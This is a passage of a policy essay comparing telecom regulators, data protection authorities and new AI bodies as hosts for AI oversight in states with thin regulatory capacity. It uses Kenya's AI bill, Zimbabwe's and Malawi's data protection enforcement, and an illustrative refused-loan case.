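# Which existing agency should oversee AI in states with thin regulatory capacity

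## What overseeing AI requires, and what thin capacity means

AI oversight means that a public authority sets rules for artificial intelligence systems, checks how firms and public offices use them, and intervenes when one causes harm. Laws that assign this work are recent. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, South Korea followed with a framework act in 2025, and in February 2026 Kenya's Senate published a bill that would create an AI commissioner. Each such law has to name someone to do the work. This is a hard choice for a government with few specialists, a small budget and slow courts, because most of the people who could do the work already have other jobs.

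The host agency is the body given the duty to oversee AI, whether it already exists or parliament creates it for the purpose. It regulates providers, the firms that build AI systems, and deployers, the firms or public offices that use them. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program from a foreign company is a deployer, and the company is the provider. In most countries the provider is abroad, which matters a good deal when someone wants to change how a system behaves.

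### The tasks and the people they need

Kenya's AI bill shows much of what overseeing AI involves. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the bill's main object is to regulate AI while protecting rights, data and public welfare, and it would set up an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The President would appoint the commissioner with Parliament's approval. According to allAfrica's *Kenya: Bill Proposes AI Regulator*, the commissioner could inspect systems, summon people, demand records on notice, sort systems by risk, write ethical guidelines and issue enforcement notices. Such an office usually also keeps a register, handles complaints, imposes fines and advises ministers. Together, these duties can be grouped into seven tasks.

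| Task | What staff do | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Write guidelines; sort uses of AI into risk classes | Legal drafting; knowledge of the field where people use the system |
| Keeping a register | Record which systems are in use, who built them and who runs them | Record-keeping, with enough technical sense to spot an empty entry |
| Taking complaints | Sort grievances, get the deployer's side, reply | Casework; local languages; an office or phone line people can reach |
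| Inspecting systems | Obtain records, test outputs, compare results across groups | Statistics, machine learning, cybersecurity |
| Ordering changes | Tell the provider or deployer what to fix and by when, then check | Engineering judgement and administrative law together |
| Fining | Prove a breach, set an amount, defend it on appeal | Investigators, accountants, trial lawyers |
| Advising government | Brief ministers; comment on bills and purchases | Policy analysis; senior staff whom ministers will hear |

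Most of the work of overseeing AI is familiar to regulators. The Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation's *Development of Regulation*, an online reference for utility regulators, lists standard setting, licensing, monitoring, complaints, policy advice and dispute settlement among their ordinary duties. Inspection is the exception, because it requires specialists who are scarce almost everywhere. The other tasks also depend on inspection, since a regulator can only guess at what repairs to order for a model that nobody has tested, and a fine without evidence will not survive an appeal.

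The European Commission's *Article 70* page says the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities enough permanent staff who between them understand AI technologies, data computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German agency that regulates telecoms, energy and other networks, adds that a market surveillance authority (the Act's term for the body that polices AI products) must be fully independent when it deals with biometrics, law enforcement, migration or the courts. Many low-income states probably could not find all the required expertise among the entire staff of one ministry.

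Inspection also has to be ongoing. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that agencies need people to test a system before use, monitor it afterwards, and decide when to change or retire it, as well as funding that continues after a national strategy is launched. Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, writing in UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), explains why older models of technical supervision help only a little. An aviation inspector can check an aircraft against a specification and trace a fault to a part, but a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from its training data and can shift as new data arrive, so a certificate goes out of date. Zandermann suggests that new supervisors begin small by naming an oversight lead and building a structured library of cases, and leave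 real-time monitoring to better-equipped states.

That advice looks sensible in light of what inspections actually turn up. Gemma Galdon Clavell and Alexandra Magaard work at Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Writing as Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, they report four faults that recur in systems across Africa, Latin America and Asia:

- The system predicts a convenient stand-in for the thing that matters.
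- Its advertised accuracy collapses once the auditor takes into account how rare the predicted event is.
- It scores people whose like never appeared in its training data.
- It still treats groups unequally after its builders delete the column that records the group.

One child-welfare model they audited, which scored 3.9 million children on 280 variables, worked in practice as a detector of poverty.

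When a program predicts a rare event, most of its flags can be false even if it is usually right. Suppose an event happens to one person in a hundred, and a program is right 90 percent of the time, both for people who will experience the event and for people who will not. Among 1,000 people, it correctly flags 9 of the 10 who will experience the event and wrongly flags 99 of the other 990, so eleven of every twelve flags are false. A competent statistician with the records could work this out in an afternoon, without a laboratory.

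Getting the records is often the harder part. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount how Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, could not get access, and published its method and human rights findings instead. They count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across the global South in ten years, and no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Other researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Contrary to the usual diagnosis, Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the gap is "a funding problem", because auditors appear wherever somebody requires audits and pays for them. Eticas does such audits on commission, so it would gain work from this remedy, but the point is fair. If money is what holds inspection back, a donor or a finance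 ministry could fix that within a few years, whereas an experienced judiciary would take longer to build.

### Four limits on regulation in poorer states

Thin regulatory capacity is a state's shortage of the specialists, money, information and court support that regulation needs. The best-known account of its causes comes from the economics of utilities. *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (Estache and Wren-Lewis 2009) surveys theoretical work on regulation, much of it by the French economist Jean-Jacques Laffont, who argued that rules designed for rich countries work poorly where institutions are weaker. The survey (a version of which opens Wren-Lewis's 2010 thesis, *Regulation of Utilities in Developing Countries*) groups these weaknesses under four headings.

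**Limited regulatory capacity** is, most simply, a shortage of money and expertise. Regulators lack money because the government is short of it or deliberately underfunds them. They must often hire on civil service pay scales, and the auditors and judges who support their work are inexperienced. In a 2002 survey by an African forum of utility regulators, a third of the agencies had to pay government-set salaries and two thirds needed the government's approval for their budgets.

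**Limited commitment** means that a state cannot bind itself to keep its promises. Between 1985 and 2000, governments and firms in Latin America renegotiated more than 40 percent of infrastructure concessions outside telecoms, usually at the government's request.

**Limited accountability** means that an agency answers to nobody in particular and can pursue its own ends. A 1999 survey of Asian regulators found very few that were transparent or accountable. An unaccountable agency is open to industry capture, in which it comes to serve the firms it regulates, and to political capture, in which it comes to serve ministers or the ruling party.

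**Limited fiscal efficiency** means the state collects taxes too poorly to pay for what users cannot afford. Wren-Lewis gives the example of Mali, which brought a private operator into its water and electricity company in 2000. It used a model that had worked in rich countries, with an independent regulator and prices that covered costs. Most people could not pay those prices, so the government had to subsidise the firm. Politicians and managers bargained constantly over the money, and the regulator gradually lost its independence. The foreign operator left after a failed renegotiation in 2005.

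Laffont's basic model, as Wren-Lewis sets it out, helps show how these weaknesses compound. A firm knows its own costs, but the government does not, so it hires a regulator, who discovers them only some of the time. When the regulator finds nothing, a low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one and earn an extra profit, *R*. A low-cost firm would therefore pay a regulator who discovers its costs up to *R* to keep quiet. Bribes are risky and hard to hide, so each is worth only a fraction *k* of its amount to the regulator. The government can keep the regulator honest by paying a reward of *kR* for every report that exposes a low-cost firm. Each unit of tax money costs society an extra λ on top of its face value, so the reward costs society λ*kR*, while letting the firm keep its secret costs λ*R*. Since *k* is less than one, the reward is always worth paying.

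Thin capacity worsens every term. Unskilled staff discover the truth less often, lax accountability makes bribes easier and pushes *k* towards one, and poor tax collection raises λ. A regulator who doubts that the reward will arrive, or whose pay scale rules it out, has little reason to refuse the bribe. An AI overseer would need different information, namely how a system behaves and whom it fails, but the firm would still know far more than the regulator and have reason to pay for the regulator's silence.

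### Why so many states have a separate regulator

Most of the evidence on these limits comes from three decades of utility reform. For much of the twentieth century, state monopolies under ministries ran phones, power and water. In *Infrastructure Privatization and Regulation*, Kessides (2005) describes how, in developing countries, managers owed their posts to political loyalty, power and water sold below cost, and large populations had no service. By the early 1990s, bad pricing and technical waste in water, railways, roads and electricity cost developing economies about $180 billion a year, nearly as much as they invested in those sectors. Debt crises then cut that investment. In Argentina, public spending on infrastructure fell from 3.1 percent of national output in the early 1980s to 0.2 percent in the late 1990s.

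Governments turned to private investors, who wanted reassurance because a company that lays cable cannot dig it up and leave, and a minister who faces voters has strong reason to hold down phone bills once the cable is in the ground. Governments therefore took regulation away from both the ministry and the operator and gave it to a separate agency, which Kessides advised them to have in place before they sold anything. Stern (2009), in *The Regulatory and Institutional Dimension of Infrastructure Services*, a paper for the UN's trade and development body, reports that almost all UN member states have had some kind of telecom regulator since 1995 and that most also have one for energy. He calls private finance the most powerful force behind the change.

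The statutes that created these agencies usually promised some legal independence, using fixed terms, the agency's own income and limits on dismissal to protect it from interference. Actual independence is how free the regulator is in practice, which can be judged, for example, by how often its heads lose their posts early. An agency can have strong legal independence but little actual independence. Stern judged the new regulators fairly successful in the European Union and Australia but much more mixed in developing countries, above all in energy, and he warned against applying an American or British model in a small, low-income African state.

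Stern distinguishes utility regulation, which exists to restrain monopolies and keep investment coming, from the regulation of food, medicines or finance, which protects people from harm. AI oversight mostly belongs with the second group, so findings about tariffs and investor confidence are of fairly little use to an AI overseer. Findings about pay, hiring, ministerial pressure and appeals should apply better, since those problems arise whatever an agency regulates. AI is harder to oversee in one respect, because a phone company has masts and a licence in the country, while a foreign AI provider may have nothing there.

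### Four candidate hosts

Telecom reform left nearly every state with a telecom regulator, which makes it the obvious candidate to oversee AI. It licenses phone and internet operators, manages the radio spectrum and settles disputes between operators. Some countries fold it into a multi-sector (or multi-utility) regulator, a single agency that also regulates utilities such as electricity and water. The data protection authority, which is usually younger, enforces the law on how organisations collect and use personal data. Sector regulators are the ministries and agencies that each supervise one field, such as banking, medicines or transport, and each could oversee AI within its field. A new AI body is an authority that parliament creates mainly to oversee AI, like Kenya's proposed commissioner. These options can overlap. For example, Kenya's bill would give the commissioner an advisory committee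 with seats for the ICT ministry and the data protection commissioner.

Governments have so far relied heavily on existing bodies to oversee AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied nineteen countries and territories and the European Union, none of which hosts a company training models at the leading edge. They recorded 144 bodies named in laws, guidance, strategies and bills published up to 30 July 2026. Of these, 53 are ministries or departments, 33 are sector regulators, 21 are advisory bodies, 15 are data protection authorities and nine are dedicated AI regulators.

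Close to four in five of the 144 bodies existed before they had any role in AI. Of these, 84 have since acquired a formal AI mandate, and the other 29 do work that touches AI without one. Governments set up the remaining 31 specifically for AI, but only four of those have enforcement powers. They are the EU's AI Office, two authorities in the United Arab Emirates, and Kenya's commissioner, who exists only in the bill. The label "dedicated AI regulator" is generous, since five of the nine bodies it covers are institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, that test models but cannot order anyone to change them.

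This is good evidence of what governments do, but weak evidence of what thinly staffed ones should do. The twenty include France, Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenya, Nigeria, India and Peru are closer to thin-capacity states. Yet even Kenya, which scores lowest on the team's index of national weight, already has a data protection commissioner and central bank rules for digital lenders. The sample has no low-income country and no Caribbean or Pacific island state. Schwab and colleagues chose it partly for regional spread and for the languages they could read, and they warn against generalising from it. They recorded the powers each body holds on paper and did not measure staff or budgets. Their texts also concern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, so a banking supervisor that handles credit scoring under an older law may not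 appear at all. Telecom regulators are not listed separately among the main types, so the count cannot show how often governments choose them. It does show that several rich states that could afford a new authority with real powers have not built one.

### A refused loan

For example, a market trader applies for a loan through an app on her phone. The lender is licensed in her country and has an office in the capital. Its app reads her mobile-money history, airtime purchases and contact list, and sends them to a scoring model. A foreign firm built the model, trained it on borrowers elsewhere, and rents it to lenders in several countries. Within a minute the app refuses her without giving a reason. Other traders with similar takings have had loans, and she wants to know why she was refused. The lender is the deployer and the foreign firm is the provider.

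The trader is invented, but the rules do have this gap. According to a University of Nairobi commentary on Kenya's bill (2026), the central bank's 2022 regulations for digital lenders acknowledge algorithmic lending but do not regulate the decision logic inside the algorithms.

Several agencies could claim her complaint. The central bank licensed the lender and can threaten to revoke the licence. The data protection authority can ask why the app needed her contact list and whether a machine alone made the decision. The telecom regulator oversees the network the app runs on and perhaps the operator whose records fed the score. A consumer agency might object to the missing explanation, and a new AI body would claim the case because it involves an AI system. Oraro & Company Advocates' *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a commentary on the Kenyan bill, predicts a similar overlap between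 the new commissioner, the data protection commissioner and the cybercrime agencies, and the law firm asks Parliament to draw clear boundaries. Where responsibilities overlap, each office may also send the trader on to the next.

Whoever takes the case will find it hard to investigate. The lender learns who repays only from the people it accepts, so its records cannot show whether the people it turned away would have paid. An inspector would need outside data, or would have to persuade the lender to approve some borrowers it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. The model is on a server in another country. Its owner has no licence, office or assets in the trader's country, and the owner's contract with the lender may forbid the lender to show the model to anyone.

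## The case for the telecom or multi-utility regulator

Of the offices that could take the trader's complaint, the telecom regulator often has the most money. Phone and internet operators pay it for their licences and for spectrum, the radio frequencies that carry calls and data, and in many countries they also pay a yearly levy on turnover. Its supporters argue that it can use this income to hire an AI inspector before the finance ministry has budgeted for one, and to keep the inspector after a donor's project ends. This works only if the agency can spend what it collects without asking the government, and most of the agencies in the 2002 African survey could not.

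The telecom regulator also employs engineers. They drive around with test phones to check that operators provide the coverage they promised, trace illegal transmitters, and test equipment before it can be sold. These staff are used to measuring a company's system themselves, although none of this work involves machine learning. Telecom statutes usually also let them enter premises and demand records, so a parliament could extend those powers to AI by amending a few sections.

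The telecom regulator can also issue licences, a power that a data protection authority usually lacks. An operator needs a licence to use the airwaves, and the regulator writes its conditions. If the operator breaks them, the regulator can warn it, fine it, refuse to renew the licence and ultimately withdraw it. The regulator could add rules on AI to these conditions. For example, if an operator uses a program to block SIM cards that look fraudulent, the regulator could require it, at the next renewal, to give every blocked customer a reason and have a person review any appeal. The regulator might not need a new statute to do this.

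Threatening to withdraw a licence has little force, because shutting down an operator with half the country's customers would cut off their calls and often their access to money, and the operator knows this. The regulator's useful power lies in licence conditions and renewals. Telecom regulators seem to agree. At a yearly symposium of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, they endorsed the Digital Regulation Platform's *GSR-26 Best Practice Guidelines* (2026), which recommend a published sequence of steps from guidance to stronger measures, with conditions for easing them.

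A multi-sector regulator can attach conditions to more licences. If it also regulates electricity, it can apply the same condition to a power company that uses software to choose which households to disconnect or which meters to check for theft. Supporters also expect it to save money by sharing staff across sectors.

### Who proposes it

The ITU symposium is where telecom regulators come closest to asking to oversee AI. The Digital Regulation Platform's *GSR-25 Best Practice Guidelines* (2025) encourage governments to update regulators' mandates, and add that this "may require oversight of digital platforms, data governance or AI". This wording stops short of claiming the role. The same passage asks for political, operational and financial independence. In 2026 ITU's development director told the meeting that regulators had to determine the institutional responses to AI governance, among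 other challenges. Yet the guidelines that the regulators endorsed there mention AI only as a tool for their own work. Telecom regulators would normally be expected to favour larger mandates for themselves, so their caution is some evidence against giving them AI oversight. India's telecom regulator recommended a separate AI authority in 2023.

Zimbabwe has come nearest to putting its telecom regulator in charge of AI, though accounts of the plan conflict. Its national AI strategy, which the President launched in March 2026, proposes a National Digital Regulatory Committee as the AI regulator. According to Business Times' *Govt unveils national AI strategy*, the government placed that committee under the Postal and Telecommunications Regulatory Authority of Zimbabwe (POTRAZ). *Legislative and Regulatory Reform in Zimbabwe's Digital Sector* (2026), from the press freedom group MISA Zimbabwe,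 instead says that the President chairs the committee, the ICT ministry is its secretariat, and POTRAZ houses only a steering committee, which would leave the telecom regulator without oversight of AI. No statute settles the matter. Tashinga Magaya, who runs an AI governance firm in Harare, stresses in African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute* that a Cabinet document cannot create a regulator and that nobody can fine a company under it.

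South Africa planned a smaller role for its telecom regulator, ICASA. Under the plan that officials presented in early 2026, existing authorities would share the oversight of AI, and ICASA would oversee digital infrastructure and communications, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). The plan matched the position of ICASA's chief executive, who had called for regulators to collaborate on AI a few months earlier, according to Broadcast Media Africa's *ICASA Proposes Strategic Approach To Regulating Artificial Intelligence And Digital Transformation* (2025). The government withdrew the draft policy in April 2026 after reports that some of its academic citations pointed to articles that do not exist.

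Malawi's ICT minister has announced an AI bill, according to ITWeb Africa's *Malawi drafts AI bill to govern public sector tech*. The Malawi Communications Regulatory Authority (MACRA) would be an obvious candidate to enforce it, since it already enforces data protection law. According to Onyeagoro (2025), *MACRA Prepares Regulatory Sandbox to Drive Malawi's Digital Innovation*, it has also been preparing a sandbox, in which firms test new products under supervision, that would cover AI. Rwanda's multi-sector regulator helped draft ethical guidelines for AI around the time of the 2023 national AI policy, but this work was advisory and did not involve enforcement.

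The best-known example of this model is Germany, which chose its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, as its main authority under the EU's AI Act. But the agency has around 3,000 staff, so its success or failure will provide very little evidence of how the model would work for a government with a few dozen telecom engineers.

### Telecom regulators that took on data protection

A better test comes from states that have already given their telecom regulator a job outside telecoms. Côte d'Ivoire gave its telecom regulator the job of enforcing data protection law in 2013, Zimbabwe did the same in a 2021 Act, Eswatini in 2022, and Malawi and Ethiopia in 2024. The job involves much of what AI oversight does, because the law applies to hospitals, banks, schools and shops, and enforcing it means getting records from organisations that would rather not share them. The Ivorian law also looks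 a little like licensing, since organisations must declare their data processing to the regulator and get its authorisation before doing the riskier kinds.

POTRAZ took on data protection when Zimbabwe's Act came into force in March 2022. Regulations issued in 2024 required firms that handle personal data for commercial purposes to get a data controller licence by 12 March 2025. A year after that deadline, several organisations still had none, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Data crackdown looms* (2026). Bulawayo24's *Potraz plots crackdown on firms* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Tsitsi Mariwo, POTRAZ's director for data protection, said it had spent three years on training and persuasion and would begin large-scale audits late in the year. POTRAZ then set 1 September as the start of mandatory inspections, four and a half years after the Act came into force. Financial institutions and health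 providers are among the priorities, according to Telecompaper's *Potraz begins mandatory data protection inspections across Zimbabwe*.

Mariwo gave two explanations that bear on thin capacity. The first is that POTRAZ has trained close to 1,200 data protection officers, who work for the organisations that hold the data, or for several of them part-time. Having firms pay for the first round of checks is a sensible response to a shortage of inspectors, though the officers depend on the firms they check for their salaries. The second is that the only sanctions so far are criminal, with up to seven years in prison for a chief executive. POTRAZ is still pressing for administrative penalties, and without them it will mostly issue warnings, because its only other option is to seek a criminal conviction.

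Malawi shows what a host regulator can do with its own money. The President signed the Government of Malawi's *Data Protection Act 2024* (2024) at the end of January 2024. It designates MACRA as the data protection authority and requires it to act without direction from anyone. An earlier draft, the Government of Malawi's *Malawi Data Protection Bill* (2022), would have created a Data Protection Office inside MACRA. The Act contains no such office, so MACRA's managers decide how many staff work on data protection. They set up a unit that has run a workshop for tourism businesses, according to Benamara's *Malawi Tourism Sector Strengthens Data Protection at MACRA Workshop* (2025), and trained financial institutions, according to TechAfrica News' *MACRA Intensifies Data Protection Compliance Efforts in Malawi's Financial Sector* (2025).

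The Act lets MACRA charge for registration, but MACRA had still not set the fees in July 2026. Its *Call for Written Submissions on Proposed Registration Fees* (2026) proposes between K50,000 and K7 million a year, depending on turnover, or about $29 to just over $4,000 by the conversion in ITWeb Africa's *Malawi advances data protection framework*. The unit had therefore worked for nearly two and a half years without the income Parliament intended for it, presumably funded by MACRA's other revenue and by donors. *Malawi Secures World Bank Backing to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Data Protection Frameworks* (Onyeagoro, 2026) reports that the World Bank renewed its support in March 2026. The unit's operation without fee income is the best evidence for the supporters' argument about money, because a free-standing authority in the same position would have had to wait or rely on grants alone.

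The Eswatini Communications Commission ordered every organisation that handles personal data to file a data map, a record of what it holds and where that information goes, by 31 March 2026. Those that failed to file risked sanctions, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026). With one such order, a small agency can get a rough register of how organisations across the economy handle personal data. Also asking which decisions computers make would be an inexpensive first step in overseeing AI.

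So far these agencies have registered and trained many organisations but decided few cases. African Law Matters notes that Zimbabwe's visible enforcement remains limited. Kenya's separate data protection commissioner issued more than 110 decisions in 2025, by Tech Hive Advisory's count. Kenya is richer and has more lawyers, and Malawi's law is only two years old, so the comparison does not show that giving the job to a telecom regulator leads to fewer decisions. Supporters can point to these agencies' record of taking on a new field, but the agencies do not yet have a record of punishing violations in it.

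ITWeb Africa's *Malawi advances cybersecurity, smart city plans* reports that MACRA is proposing an AI pilot in Blantyre with intelligent surveillance cameras. If MACRA also oversaw AI, it would inspect a system that it had sponsored. Jimmy Kainja, who writes on surveillance and digital rights in Malawi, recounts that a phone subscriber sued MACRA over its purchase of a monitoring system designed for lawful interception. Telecom regulators elsewhere have passed on ministers' orders to shut down the internet, and people who remember that may not bring them complaints about a government algorithm.

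### Deployers without a telecom licence

The main objection to this host is that hospitals, employers and welfare offices hold no telecom licence. Telecom law hardly covers AI even within telecom networks. Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *AI Regulation in Telecommunications*, compared the laws of ten countries and found that telecom rules deal mainly with cybersecurity and contain little on models whose accuracy drifts, decisions that nobody can explain, or bias. Parliaments can fill this gap in the statutes, but a telecom regulator would bring no body of AI rules to the job.

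Zimbabwe and Malawi dealt with the missing licence by creating a new one. *The Cyber and Data Protection Act* (2026), by the lawyers' group Veritas in The Zimbabwean, explains that an organisation in Zimbabwe falls under the Act even if it only holds data on its computers, because holding data counts as processing it. POTRAZ's planned audits cover any organisation with data on more than 50 people. Malawi requires registration only from organisations that process the data of more than 10,000 residents, or data significant to the country's economy, society or security. Malawi's threshold looks much wiser for a thinly staffed agency, because a regulator that has to license every pharmacy and primary school will tie up its few staff in paperwork.

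A telecom regulator's licensing power is also weaker in other fields. A phone company needs spectrum, and an inspector with a receiver can find an unlicensed transmitter from the street. But a clinic can keep patient records without a valid certificate, and no sensible regulator would close a hospital over its paperwork. The fact that organisations can keep working without a certificate helps explain how those in Zimbabwe could ignore the deadline for a year.

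A telecom regulator's expertise would also apply only partly to AI. Its engineers could check whether a program that reads chest X-rays gives the same answer twice, and a statistician on staff could compare its error rates for men and women. But they could not tell which of its mistakes a doctor would have caught, or how many false alarms a clinic can handle in a day. Hiring programs raise questions of labour law that don't come up in disputes between phone companies.

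Supporters reply that this objection assumes AI is used everywhere as it is in rich countries. In a state with few hospitals and little formal employment, they say, most people first encounter an automated decision on a phone, when an operator blocks a SIM card or an app refuses a loan. Phone records also affect decisions in other sectors. Nigeria's telecom regulator has opened a portal that shows banks whether a number is active, disconnected, flagged for fraud or moved to a new SIM card, according to Mondaq's *TMT Nuggets Q2 2026* (2026). If the portal flags a number by mistake, a bank may freeze an innocent customer's payments because of a faulty telecom record.

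Telecom staff also know where phone records are misleading. Many Malawians use more than one SIM card, so *Driving digital transformation of the economy in Malawi* (2026), a report by the mobile operators' association GSMA, counts fewer mobile users than MACRA does. A credit model based on airtime purchases from one SIM card misses part of what such a customer spends, and a bank examiner might not think to ask about that.

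The reply is persuasive for fraud checks, SIM registration and the records behind credit scores. It is weaker for mobile money, which is the largest part of the claim. Phone companies run mobile-money services, but central banks usually license and supervise these services as payments. A telecom regulator that wanted to inspect how a mobile-money lender scores its borrowers would therefore be entering an area that another agency oversees.

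The telecom or multi-utility regulator has a stronger claim where the other candidates do not yet exist. By April 2026, 44 of the African Union's member states had a data protection law and 37 had an authority in operation, according to *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a dashboard from CIPIT, a Nairobi research centre. Most of the 17 states without an authority probably have a telecom regulator with offices, paid staff and some inspectors, whereas a data protection authority would still have to be set up.

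### The refused loan under Malawi's law

If the trader works in Blantyre, she has ninety days from the refusal to complain to MACRA in writing, and MACRA must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous or vexatious. She can also demand a copy of her data from the lender, which has thirty days to supply it.

The easiest breach for MACRA to prove would be a missing impact assessment, because it wouldn't need to know how the model works. A lender that uses automated processing or profiling must submit an assessment to MACRA before it starts, unless the minister has exempted it, so MACRA can prove the breach from its own records. MACRA may also have a good case over the contact list. Lenders may collect only the data they need, and this one would have to explain why it needs the names of people who never applied for a loan.

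The refusal is harder to challenge. Malawi's Act gives her a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that significantly affects her, but not if she consented or the decision was necessary for entering into a contract. The lender will claim both exceptions, since she tapped "agree" and was asking for a contract. Even then, it must take "appropriate measures" to safeguard her interests. European data protection law specifies what such measures include, such as review by a person. The Malawian Act doesn't define them, so MACRA could do so in guidelines, which would help every borrower, while a ruling on her complaint would help only her.

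To test the score, MACRA can order any person to produce documents or to hand over electronic information in machine-readable form. The Act allows a person to refuse only if another written law forbids disclosure. A contract is not a written law, so the lender could not refuse on the grounds that it had promised to keep the provider's model secret. In practice, MACRA could not enforce the Act against the provider itself, even though the Act covers foreign firms that process data to offer services to people in Malawi.

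MACRA would have to work through the lender. The Act restricts transfers of personal data to foreign recipients that do not protect it adequately, so if MACRA found a breach, it could order the lender to stop sending applications to the foreign server. The lender would again argue that applicants had consented. If MACRA won, the lender would have to change providers or persuade its provider to cooperate, and either would put more pressure on the foreign firm than a letter from Malawi's government.

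At the end, MACRA can order the lender to comply, to stop the practice, to compensate the trader or to give up the profits it made from the breach. It can itself impose a penalty of up to K20 million, about $11,600 at the same rate, which is less than three years of registration fees for a firm in the top band. It may also make any other order it considers just, which might include having a loan officer decide the trader's application again. The lender can ask the High Court to review any of these decisions.

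MACRA could cancel the lender's registration as a data controller if the lender has more than 10,000 customers, but it would have no power over the lender's permission to lend, which the central bank controls. MACRA's telecom licensing powers would apply only if a phone operator supplied the airtime records behind the score. MACRA could then attach conditions to that supply, for instance that lenders receive the records only if they explain each refusal in writing. That would be the only remedy in the case that a standalone data protection authority could not also impose.

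In Harare, the same trader would depend on POTRAZ and a less certain law. Magaya treats Zimbabwe's data protection Act as the remedy for automated credit scoring, and thinks many firms are already exposed under its provisions on automated processing. CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025), a study from a digital rights organisation, found no explicit provisions on automated decisions, explanations, audits or redress. Magaya also proposes a statutory right to an explanation, which suggests that this right, at least, is missing. POTRAZ could inspect the lender, issue a directive or a warning, and raise the matter when the lender's data licence came up for yearly renewal. To go further, it would need a prosecutor, and few would pursue a chief executive over one refused loan.

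## The case for the data protection authority

Nearly everything MACRA could do for the trader came from Malawi's data protection law rather than telecom law. Supporters of the data protection authority argue that if the useful powers are already in that statute, the agency whose main job is to enforce it can start overseeing AI now, while parliament is still debating an AI act.

The data protection statute also covers AI deployers that telecom law does not. Raji studied twenty African data protection laws and found that all of them cover public bodies as well as private firms. Coverage of public bodies is important because people cannot go elsewhere when a government office treats them badly. CIPIT (2024) gives Kenya's affordable housing project and South Africa's automated allocation of school places as examples of public-sector systems. Anyone who thinks an organisation has misused their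 data can complain to the authority, and 65 percent of the laws Raji studied also allow them to sue.

The authority's reach over government is limited, though, because data protection laws usually exempt national security. Ghana's 2012 Act at least required a minister to certify the exemption, but a bill the government introduced in October 2025 would drop the certificate, according to *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, a study by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. A police force that wanted to use facial recognition could then claim the exemption and leave less of a record.

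Many African states will also have to pay for a data protection authority whether or not it oversees AI. According to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026), the digital trade protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area obliges states to adopt or keep a data protection law that applies across all sectors. Many of the authorities are badly short of money and staff, and a few exist only on paper. But a government that has to fix this anyway can add AI oversight for less than a second agency would cost.

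### How the right against automated decisions works

The right against solely automated decisions, which the trader could invoke in Malawi, comes from Europe. Most African and Latin American versions follow Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies if the decision affects a person legally or in a similarly serious way. Suppose a program assigns a child to a secondary school two hours from home, and the parents complain. The authority would work through five questions:

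1. Did the organisation use personal data to make a decision about an identifiable person? It did, because the program used the child's address and marks.
2. Did the program decide alone? If an official considered the case and could have changed the result, the right does not apply. European regulators do not count an official who signs every list unread.
3. Does the decision have a legal or similarly serious effect? A school place does, and a recommended video does not.
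4. Does an exception apply? Besides consent and contract, which the lender in Malawi would claim, the usual one is that a law authorises the decision. The school authority would look for a clause in the education statute.
5. If an exception applies, did the organisation still provide safeguards? The parents should normally be able to have a person look at the case, give their side and contest the result.

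The second question is the easiest to dodge, since an organisation can put a clerk at the end of the process. To prove that the clerk never reads the files, an investigator has to interview staff or check how long each file stayed open. Ecuador's 2021 law avoids this problem by covering decisions based "solely or partially" on automated processing, and Angola's draft law would cover semi-automated decisions too. States with few investigators would do well to copy this wording.

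Chile's 2024 law is a good model for the fifth question. *The Rise of AI Authorities* (2026), a comparison of Latin American laws and bills by Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and Da Rosa Lazarotto, reports that the law lists the safeguards: information, an explanation, human intervention, a chance to give one's view, and a review of the decision. Malawi's phrase "appropriate measures" leaves MACRA to decide what the safeguards should be.

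Brazil's version gives people a remedy after the decision. Under Article 20 of its data protection law, a person can request a review of a decision made solely by a machine, including one that sets a credit profile. The organisation must explain its criteria on request, though it may withhold trade secrets, and the authority may audit the system for discrimination. The article does not require a human reviewer, but in June 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved a bill that would add human review, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

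All these versions work best for someone who knows a machine made the decision. The trader knows only that the app refused her, and the parents may think an official chose the school. An authority that waits for complaints will probably miss most of these decisions.

Most African countries already have the right in law. A survey from around 2024 by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found it in 35 of the continent's 39 data protection laws, and found fairness as a general principle in 32. CIPIT counted 44 laws by April 2026, so the right now appears in 35 to 40 of them, depending on how many of the five additional laws include it.

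The count also depends on what qualifies as granting the right. CIPIT counts Ghana, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes Ghana's 2012 Act as requiring only that organisations notify people of automated decisions. CIPIT's *Automated Decision-Making Policies in Africa* (2023) adds that the laws of South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya grant rights over automated decisions without clearly defining them, so the authorities there have to work out the boundaries themselves.

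### Data protection law as a route to AI rules in Africa

African authorities have been stopping AI systems under data protection laws for years. The IAPP survey describes a moratorium on facial recognition that Morocco's authority imposed in 2019 and extended to the end of 2020. In 2023 Senegal's authority rejected a company's application to use facial recognition on its employees, and Kenya's suspended Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises for digital identification. All three cases were about whether face or iris data could be collected at all, and none seems to have required the authority to test how well a system worked, which is the harder part of overseeing AI.

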